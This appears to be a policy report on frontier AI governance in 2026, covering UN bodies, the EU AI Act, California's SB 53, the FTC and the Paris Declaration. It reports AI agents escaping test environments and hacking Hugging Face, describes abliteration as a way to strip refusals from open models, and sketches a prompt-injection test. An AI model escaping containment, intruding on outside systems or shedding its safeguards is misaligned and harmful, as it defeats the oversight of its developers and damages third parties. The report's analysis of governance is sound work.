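The panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues for several of its points on safety, so the two reports are not independent and their agreement should count for less. But events have supported the panel's finding on control. In the month the panel published it, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

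### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The panel presented its report to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries.

The two diplomats who chaired the meeting, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, were responsible for the summary. It is not a text that governments negotiated, so it does not bind them even politically. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an outline by the UN's technology office, the co-chairs observed "emerging convergence" in four areas:

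1. AI holds great promise if governments weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so poorer ones need investment and cooperation.
3. Developers and governments must consider human rights throughout a system's life, and protect children in particular.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to cooperate.

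The outline lists no disputes, but the 163 delegations probably had some. The United States and China disagreed openly about global governance in September, and co-chairs who want everyone to return have a reason to emphasise agreement. The outline also does not list safety as a separate area, although "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI was one of the meeting's four themes. UN secretary-general António Guterres had given the Dialogue four priorities, which the research institute IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Only capacity appears in the outline.

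The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a session held immediately after the Dialogue, where people from civil society, universities, industry and international bodies discussed red lines for AI and a principle that systems must remain controllable. They also wanted to know more about how the organisers choose the Dialogue's agenda.

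### Why neither body monitors compliance

The Assembly did not ask the panel or the Dialogue to check whether anyone keeps a commitment. The panel summarises existing research, and its reports must be "non-prescriptive". It has no right to see a developer's models or internal test results. The Dialogue is a "platform to discuss" and meets for at most two days a year.

A clinic in northern Ethiopia can therefore read about the insecticide error in the panel's report, but nobody at the UN is responsible for checking whether the developer has fixed it.

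These limits probably made the two bodies possible. A government that would have rejected international inspectors could accept a scientific summary and an annual meeting, and researchers from the United States, China, Russia and Iran could sign the same report. The panel may still move closer to monitoring, because it plans a paper on governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness. It could find, for example, that promises of outside testing rarely lead to published results, but naming the companies responsible would be harder because the panel is supposed to stay out of politics.

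Funding is another weakness. The UN supports both bodies from its existing resources, and the Assembly encourages states, foundations and companies to make voluntary contributions. These contributions must be public, but an AI developer could still help pay for the panel that assesses its industry.

### Requests to the Security Council

The Security Council has 15 members and, unlike the Assembly, can impose legal duties on every UN member state. At a debate on AI in September 2025, its members disagreed about whether governance should be centralised or left to national frameworks, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026.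 One reason for concern was the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had traced about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days.

Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gives the most detailed account of their requests in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Stanciuc also reports that Bengio called for licensing.

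| Speaker | What he asked for |
| --- | --- |
| Yoshua Bengio | Licensing of frontier AI; a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks; fast, accurate incident reporting; secure channels for sharing threats and vulnerabilities |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to assess models and verify commitments; common testing standards and notice of serious incidents |
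| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger standards for disclosing incidents, perhaps including mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did; more use of open-source AI |

All four wanted better reporting of incidents, which may be the easiest request to meet because it does not require governments to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Meeting Amodei's request for verification would do more, since most existing commitments lack it. His proposed ban would add less than it seems to, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its member states to develop such weapons, and in 2004 the Security Council ordered all states to outlaw their development by terrorists and other private groups. A new agreement would be more useful if it specified the safeguards that developers must build into their models.

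Altman also argued that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. OpenAI could adopt this rule without waiting for the UN, but its safety framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Bengio rejected the idea that developers are trapped in a race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he told the Council. Altman answered that the most important decisions need democratic processes and cooperation between countries, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

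### Britain, the United States and China

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency and seek a single set of global safety standards (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had presented Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement (Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026)). Britain cannot compel the countries its plan depends on, which Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues must include both the United States and China.

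The United States opposes any new global structure for governing AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". Earlier that month, a White House official had said that the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). This is a change of direction for the United States, which led the 2024 resolution, although that resolution did not create an oversight body either. Six days after the Council met, President Trump signed the accord under which six companies would largely police themselves.

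China is more open to a role for the UN. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke mostly about access. He argued that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, warned against forcing countries to take sides, and promoted open-source models. Such models suit China's developers and many poorer countries, but are harder to protect against misuse. Supporting UN oversight has also required little of China so far, because the UN has no power to inspect Chinese developers.

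In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. When the General Assembly set up the panel and the Dialogue a month later, it gave the organisation no role, so the organisation has no authority over those bodies or over UN members that do not join it.

### Wide membership and little power over companies

The UN's main advantage is that it includes countries that the other commitments leave out. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Few of them can test a frontier model themselves, and the panel gives their governments an assessment that neither a developer nor a rival power wrote. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity as other avenues for cooperation shrink. China takes part in both UN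 bodies but did not sign the ministers' Seoul statement on thresholds.

But American and Chinese firms develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and private companies produced 91 percent of notable models in 2025. The UN can reach these firms only through their governments. On 24 November 2026, Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI and for "credible and independent oversight", and insisted that accountability must extend to the companies (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Others have proposed an international inspection agency. Neither idea can work without the cooperation of the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

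The Council's 2004 order on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons shows how the UN could reach private companies. It required every state to pass and enforce laws against private groups that seek these weapons. The Council could similarly require states to make developers report serious AI incidents. Such a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which include the United States and China. After Kratsios's speech, an American veto seems likely if the resolution creates a new body, but perhaps less likely if it only asks national authorities to share reports.

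The General Assembly offers a slower route that no single state can veto. The second Dialogue is due to meet in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. In the session that begins in September 2027, the Assembly will review the Compact and may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Governments could use the co-chairs' consultations to agree on what counts as an AI incident without creating a new institution. Developers in every country could then report the same events in the same way.

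## How voluntary promises became legal duties

Companies promised in Seoul to have a safety framework and follow it. The European Union and California have since written versions of that promise into law, and unlike the UN, they can compel AI developers to comply. In the United States, a company that misleads the public about its safety practices may also break much older consumer-protection law.

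### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must test such a model, including by deliberately attacking it, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025. The Act leaves most of the detail to other documents.

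The most important of these is the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission says a company that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must prove compliance in another way. By contrast, a company that refused to sign the Seoul commitments had no duty to follow them.

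The Code partly substitutes for a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that gives companies following it a legal presumption of compliance. Slow work on such standards helped delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. An amendment moved those rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original date, although models already on the market when those duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

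### The safety chapter, step by step

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments on safety and security.

| Step | What the Code asks | What companies promised in Seoul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Framework | Give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy; reassess it at least yearly; log changes and reasons | Publish a framework; explain changes |
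| 2. Identify risks | Cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and look for others | Assess severe risks, with no fixed list |
| 3. Analyse risks | Use state-of-the-art tests; estimate likelihood and severity; give outside evaluators free access after release | Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
| 4. Decide | Set measurable risk tiers with a safety margin; proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Set thresholds; stop if risk stays above them |
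| 5–6. Protect | Use safeguards that withstand attack; specify which thieves and insiders security must stop | Explain safeguards; protect unreleased model weights |
| 7. Report on the model | Justify the decision to proceed to the AI Office, with test results | Inform the public, with no deadline |
| 8. Assign responsibility | Make people responsible for risk at every level of the company | Assign "sufficient" people and money |
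| 9. Report incidents | Send a first report within two to 15 days | No required incident reports |
| 10. Publish | Publish summaries "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce risk | Publish the framework |

The fourth step resembles the Seoul promise to stop. The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must justify that decision to a regulator. Its tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Google DeepMind's threshold based on unspecified "historical rates" of progress would be hard to defend under this rule.

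The Code also adds a safety margin. Suppose a company sets a limit of 5 percent on the share of untrained people who can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with its model's help, and 4 percent succeed in its test. The model passes under the Seoul text, but the Code requires the company to allow for the chance that its test missed some of the model's abilities or that criminals will get around its safeguards, so 4 percent may be too close to the limit.

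The Code makes no exception for a company with careless competitors. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it may proceed only if the risk is acceptable, although its own policy no longer contains a general promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors, as several companies do, could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. Under the Code, the AI Office can at least challenge a company that calls a risk acceptable because a rival's model is equally dangerous.

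The Code replaces "as appropriate" with fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report, including the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

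The public may learn less under the Code than under the Seoul commitments, because a company might have to publish only a summary, or nothing. Mistral, for example, never published the framework it promised in Seoul. It has signed the Code, so it must give the AI Office a framework for any model with systemic risk, but its customers may never see it.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must prove in other ways that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list either. Nine of the 20 Seoul signatories have accepted the safety chapter.

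The Act still applies to Meta, which refused to sign the Code, but the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatories could still face penalties, since the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not penalise providers of general-purpose models during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and order a company to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes these powers. Days before the powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a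 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received requests. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it find what companies leave out of their reports.

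Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had sent requests after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI's reporting shows the effect of the duty and its limits. OpenAI notified the EU of the attack on Hugging Face under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But it filed no formal report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that it had not filed one in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*,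 which adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act's powers reach a model that a company is still testing. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the Commission's view that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out that the Act is product law, built around placing something on the market. A recall cannot protect anyone from a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests that regulators clarify which precautions they can require, such as cutting off a model's internet access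 until its developer fixes a problem.

Up to early December, the reported enforcement of the Act against general-purpose models consisted of requests for information, with no fine or recall. A Commission spokesperson had exaggerated in September by saying that the Act was "fully enforced" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report after incidents.

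### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster (2025)). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

These companies must write, publish and follow a framework that covers catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They must review it every year and publish any material change, and the reason for it, within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. When they release a model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses and their assessment of its catastrophic risks. California therefore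 requires companies to publish much of what the EU's Code lets them send privately to a regulator.

Outsiders have the least information about companies' internal use of their own models. Companies must send summaries of the catastrophic risks from this use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which does not publish them. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

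The Office of Emergency Services also receives reports of critical safety incidents. A developer has 15 days to report one, or 24 hours to tell the authorities if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm, such as loss of control, which counts only if it causes death or injury. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not be reportable, although the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

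Employees who work on these risks can report dangers and violations to the authorities, and according to the law firm Steptoe, they can sue an employer that retaliates. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns. This protection could matter more than the fines, because an employee may be the only person who knows that a company skipped a test. But legislators removed contractors from the protection, which excludes many of the people companies hire for red-teaming.

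The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, a company can face a penalty for failing to publish a required document, making a false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance, or failing to follow its own framework. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

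New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

### The incentive to write a vaguer framework

SB 53 requires a company to obey its framework but lets the company write most of it, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished some tests three days late. Under the law, a similar disclosure could expose a company to a fine. A rival that had promised only to test its models "regularly" could test them half as often without breaking its framework.

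An early dispute over SB 53 shows how an ambiguous safety framework can protect the company that wrote it. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it had complied. Fortune reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also work autonomously over long periods. OpenAI may have intended that meaning from the start, but clearer wording would have settled the question before the release.

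The timing of Anthropic's retreat also fits the theory, since SB 53 had been in effect for less than eight weeks when the company dropped its general promise to pause. But most of the evidence suggests that the law is not the main cause. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 already used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final decision. Anthropic attributed its retreat to competition and the difficulty of measuring risk, not to legal liability. The $1 million fine is also only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, so the bad publicity from a violation might hurt the company more. To separate the effect of the law from that of competition, researchers could compare how frameworks changed at companies that SB 53 covers and at companies too small to be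 covered.

Legislators can reduce the incentive by setting minimum requirements for what frameworks contain. SB 53 does this in part by listing subjects that every framework must address, including thresholds, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, but a company can still address each of them vaguely. The EU's requirement for measurable tiers protects better, provided that the AI Office rejects tiers that nobody can measure. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53, so the first court cases may determine whether vague wording protects companies.

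### When a broken promise becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, and it does not need a law about AI to do so. To show deception, it must establish that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their decisions.

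The FTC has used this power against broken promises before. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated the order. As this case shows, the main limit on the FTC's power is that it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking an order that followed.

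This law covers some AI safety promises better than others. A hospital choosing a model might well rely on a false claim that outside experts test every release, but it may be difficult to show that a promise about the security of model weights influenced anyone's choice of chatbot. Vague promises are even harder to challenge, as are promises that a company made sincerely and later withdrew in public.

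In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, in an inquiry that began that summer. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that either company has broken the law. It is too early to know whether the FTC will focus on the companies' voluntary commitments or on other statements about their products.

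### One skipped test under three laws

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US consumer protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can act | The Commission, through its AI Office | The state attorney general | The FTC; state authorities under their own laws |
| Main evidence | Company reports, documents it must hand over, and the regulator's own tests | Published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers | Public statements, compared with internal documents and testimony |
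| What the regulator must show | A breach of the Act's duties | A breach of SB 53, including of the company's own framework | A misleading statement that mattered to customers |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall | $1 million per violation | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion promises in its published framework that outsiders will test every new model, then releases one that only its own staff have tested. It sells the model in Europe and California.

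If the company had signed the Code, the AI Office would be the first to notice the lack of outside evaluation, because the company's report on the model must include any available reports from outside evaluators or justify their absence. The Office could test the model itself, order the company to reduce the risks, and in a serious case fine it up to €300 million. But the Office would have to show that the company had breached the Act, and a good reason for using only internal tests might be a sufficient defence.

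California's attorney general would have a simpler case, because the company broke its own framework. The fine would be at most $1 million, and the attorney general might never learn of the violation unless an employee reported it. The FTC would need to show that the promise had misled customers about something that mattered to them, which would probably be easier if the company had repeated the promise in its advertising.

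If the company had instead promised outside testing "where appropriate" in its framework, the Californian and FTC cases would be much weaker. The AI Office could still ask why the company considered its own tests sufficient, because the Act requires the company to assess the model's risks regardless of what it promised.

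## The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, heads of state, heads of government and company chiefs signed a voluntary joint commitment on the safety of frontier models. States and companies had signed separate documents at the Seoul summit, but in Paris they all signed the same text. It contains promises by all signatories, by governments alone and by developers alone.

The French presidency (Élysée) published the declaration as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the most complete list of states.

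### Who signed

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that around 50 people took part in the discussions, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. The list of signatories changed within a day.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
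| --- | --- | --- |
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn | The same companies without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

The earlier list comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and matches press reports of six countries and ten companies. Canada noted that the declaration was still open to new endorsements, which explains the three extra states on the Dutch list but not why that list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer.

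The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so Macron overstated the result when he wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are on neither list. Of the six companies that had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris. Some of the other signatories have little to do with the most dangerous capabilities. Synthesia, for example, makes videos with artificial presenters.

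### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The declaration cites several earlier efforts, including a statement that the leaders of Finland and Norway had launched on 21 September. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They called for:

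1. companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks;
2. governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation;
3. UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

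At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the total at 21 countries and the Commission. France was not among the first signatories (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*).

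Only five of the Call's first 20 countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) are on the Dutch list for Paris. The list omits Germany, Spain, Kenya, Singapore and Australia, among others. It also omits the Commission, which can fine developers under the AI Act.

The Paris text is also milder than the Call. It doesn't mention testing before deployment or capability thresholds, and instead of a possible institution, it offers to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. This is probably because the Call's signatories were mostly asking others to act, while in Paris the companies had to accept the wording themselves. Macron gained the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, possibly by accepting weaker promises.

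### A common framework and published findings

In the first commitment, governments, researchers and developers promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would be based on shared technical standards and tools, and would focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The New Delhi declaration, nine months earlier, had left out these dangers. The signatories expect the network of government AI institutes to help make results comparable, although only four of its ten members (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) signed.

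The signatories also "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This goes further than the Hiroshima questionnaire, which companies can complete without giving any test results.

Suppose two developers each test an AI agent on the same 1,000 web pages, each containing a hidden instruction to forward the user's private files. The first agent obeys 40 (4 percent) and the second obeys 300 (30 percent). A hospital choosing an agent to sort its email could see which one to avoid. If each developer had used its own pages and definition of failure, the hospital could conclude little from the two numbers.

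The declaration doesn't define "non-sensitive". The second developer could plausibly argue that publishing its result would invite attacks. A sensible rule would be to publish the failure rate and keep the wording of the successful attacks private, but someone would still have to write it. The declaration doesn't name a host for the repository or set a date for opening it. It only suggests what the repository "could encompass", such as red-teaming protocols and stress test results.

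### Standards, outside evaluation and shutdown

In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation by third parties.

The effect of this promise depends on what standards exist, though it sounds like the firmest in the declaration. Companies already have to follow standards that are law, and they have nothing to comply with in countries that have no standard. The promise matters most when an authority recognises a standard without making it compulsory. For example, if Canada's government recognised a voluntary standard for testing AI agents, Cohere could no longer treat it as optional without breaking its promise.

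The wording may also have a gap, because the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models in Finland, France and the Netherlands, is not a national authority. Companies must obey the Office by law, so the gap probably matters little in practice.

The commitments made by developers alone are less firm. They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also commit to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer whose existing practice is to give outsiders two days with a finished model could therefore continue to do so.

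The declaration's most original promise is that developers will put in place "fail-safe mechanisms" for halting a model, even one still in training or used only inside the company. In Seoul, companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain, but they did not promise to build the means to halt one that was already running. The White House accord covers monitoring during training, and a shutdown mechanism lets the people doing that monitoring stop the model when they see a problem.

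The declaration does not specify when a developer must use the mechanism or who may order its use. OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions over five days in their attack on Hugging Face. At that average rate, they would have carried out nearly 150 more actions if the company had needed an hour to find an executive with the authority to stop them. A useful promise would have named a trigger, such as any unauthorised contact with an outside system, and let the engineer on duty use the mechanism without approval.

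The promise covers only operations "within their control". That limit is reasonable because a developer cannot switch off a copy of its model on someone else's computer, but it leaves the public unprotected once someone has downloaded or stolen a model.

### From "commit" to "acknowledge"

The drafters chose different verbs for different subjects.

| Who promises | Subject | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
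| Everyone | Common framework for evaluation | "are committed to establishing" |
| Everyone | Publishing non-sensitive findings | "agree to publish" |
| Everyone | Following standards from national authorities | "commit to ensure" |
| Everyone | Classifying and sharing incidents | "recognize the value" |
| Developers | Disclosure of risks; means of shutdown | "commit" |
| Developers | Governance structure with independent oversight | "committed to working on" |
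| Developers | Real-time monitoring, internal red-teaming, protection for researchers who raise concerns | "recognize the importance" |
| Developers | Removal of safeguards, including from open-weight models | "acknowledge the risk" |
| Governments | Liability for large-scale damage | "recognize the need" |
| Governments | Channels for whistleblowers | "commit to offer" |

A company that recognises or acknowledges something agrees that it matters, but need not change its practice. The wording for developers is weakest on open-weight models. The text mentions "abliteration", a technique that finds the part of a model's internal activity associated with refusing requests and edits the weights to suppress it. Afterwards the model answers questions it used to refuse. The technique needs little data and no large computer, but it requires access to the weights, so it mainly threatens open models.

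In the declaration, developers acknowledge this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models for research, innovation and safety. Several signatories have a commercial interest in such mild wording. Mistral and Black Forest Labs release open weights, and Hugging Face hosts models that other people have modified. Open models do help outside researchers, including those who study safety. Still, the developers could have promised to try abliteration on their own models before release and publish what the altered models could do, while remaining free to release the weights.

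The governments recognise that the law should clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders, but they don't promise to pass any law. One reason they give is that this would provide AI companies with legal certainty.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

In the third commitment, the signatories say they "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and describe rapid alerts as essential. However, they say only that they see value in aligning how they classify incidents and in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control, and earlier signs that serious harm may follow.

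At the UN Security Council in September, Altman, Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face had all asked for better incident reporting. All four are connected to the declaration, Bengio through his organisation LawZero, but it contains no duty to report incidents.

The promise on whistleblowers is firmer. Governments commit to offer secure, confidential channels through which employees and "other relevant stakeholders" can raise concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. That phrase could cover contractors, whom California's legislators removed from their own law. The promise also covers staff of companies that did not sign, because it is a political commitment by governments and applies to people who work in their countries. Google did not sign, but the United Kingdom did, so a researcher at Google DeepMind in London should be able to use a British channel. Most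 staff of the leading American developers work in the United States and would gain nothing. Even in the nine signatory states, a confidential channel is of limited use if employers can still sue people who use it for breaking a confidentiality agreement, so some governments may have to change their laws.

### What a shared incident report needs

Before countries can share incident reports, they have to agree on what counts as an incident, how to grade it, how soon to report it and to whom. The OECD has done part of this work. In 2024 it proposed defining an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to certain kinds of harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. In 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 items, seven of them mandatory.

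The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the declaration, since both Hugging Face and the developer of the agents involved signed it.

| What a report needs | Paris Declaration | OECD framework | Attack on Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | Refers to cyber and "AI control incidents" without defining them | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | An incident, most naturally as harm to property |
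| Severity classes | None | From hazard to incident, serious incident and disaster | Incident or serious incident, depending on the damage |
| Deadline | "Timely" | None | Five days under the EU's Code for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Companies or governments, none named | Left to each country | The EU's AI Office, which OpenAI notified |

The definition is easy to apply in this case, but it is harder to judge how severe the incident was. The count of about 17,600 actions is a poor measure of severity, because most of them could have been harmless searches, and a single stolen password might do more damage than all the rest. A report would need to state what the agents accessed, changed or copied, and whether they could have gone on to attack Hugging Face's customers.

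The European deadline would have been too late for a useful warning. The attack lasted five days, so a developer that learned of it on the first day could have met the deadline by reporting it as it was ending. A full account of the causes takes weeks, but a developer could send a two-line alert with the affected systems and the method of entry the same day, and other companies could use it to check their defences. The signatories seem to have had both in mind, since they mention rapid alerts as well as reports, but they set no time limit for either.

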